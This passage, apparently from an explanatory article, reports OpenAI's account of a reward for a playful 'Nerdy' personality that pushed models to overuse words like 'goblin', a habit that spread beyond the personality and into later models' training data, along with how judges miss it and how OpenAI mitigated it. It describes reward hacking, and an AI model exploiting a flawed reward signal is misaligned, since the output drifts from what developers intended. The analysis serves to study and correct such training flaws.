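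ChatGPT then offered a choice of personalities, including a playful one called Nerdy. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions. On average, a Nerdy response contained about 78 times as many mentions as a non-Nerdy one. OpenAI compared training outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same tasks that didn't. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to score the outputs with these words higher in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI examined.

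Training applied that reward only when the model had instructions to be Nerdy, but mentions increased by nearly the same proportion without those instructions as with them. Shared parameters, which spread errors between prompts in the multiplication experiment, may explain this. OpenAI also describes a second route, in which developers reuse a model's outputs as examples for supervised fine-tuning, so a habit that reinforcement learning has made common enters the training data of later models. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples that mentioned goblins and gremlins. Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons also appeared suspiciously often, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

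The account is OpenAI's own. It includes no comparison run without the Nerdy reward, so it doesn't separate the two routes. The link to the reward itself is well supported, because the outputs that scored higher came from the same tasks as those that scored lower.

A judge that reads only one response has no basis for penalizing a single mention of a goblin. Overuse of a word becomes apparent only when someone compares how often it occurs in the model's outputs and in other text. A discriminator could in principle learn this difference if it read the actual wording rather than a summary.

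OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words from its training data. GPT-5.5 was already in training by then, and it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 even though it never had the Nerdy personality. For Codex, its coding agent, OpenAI resorted to an instruction. According to Gizmodo's *The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us*, the company told the model twice not to mention goblins, pigeons or other creatures unless they were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant". OpenAI has also published a command that starts Codex without the instruction, for users who want the goblins back.
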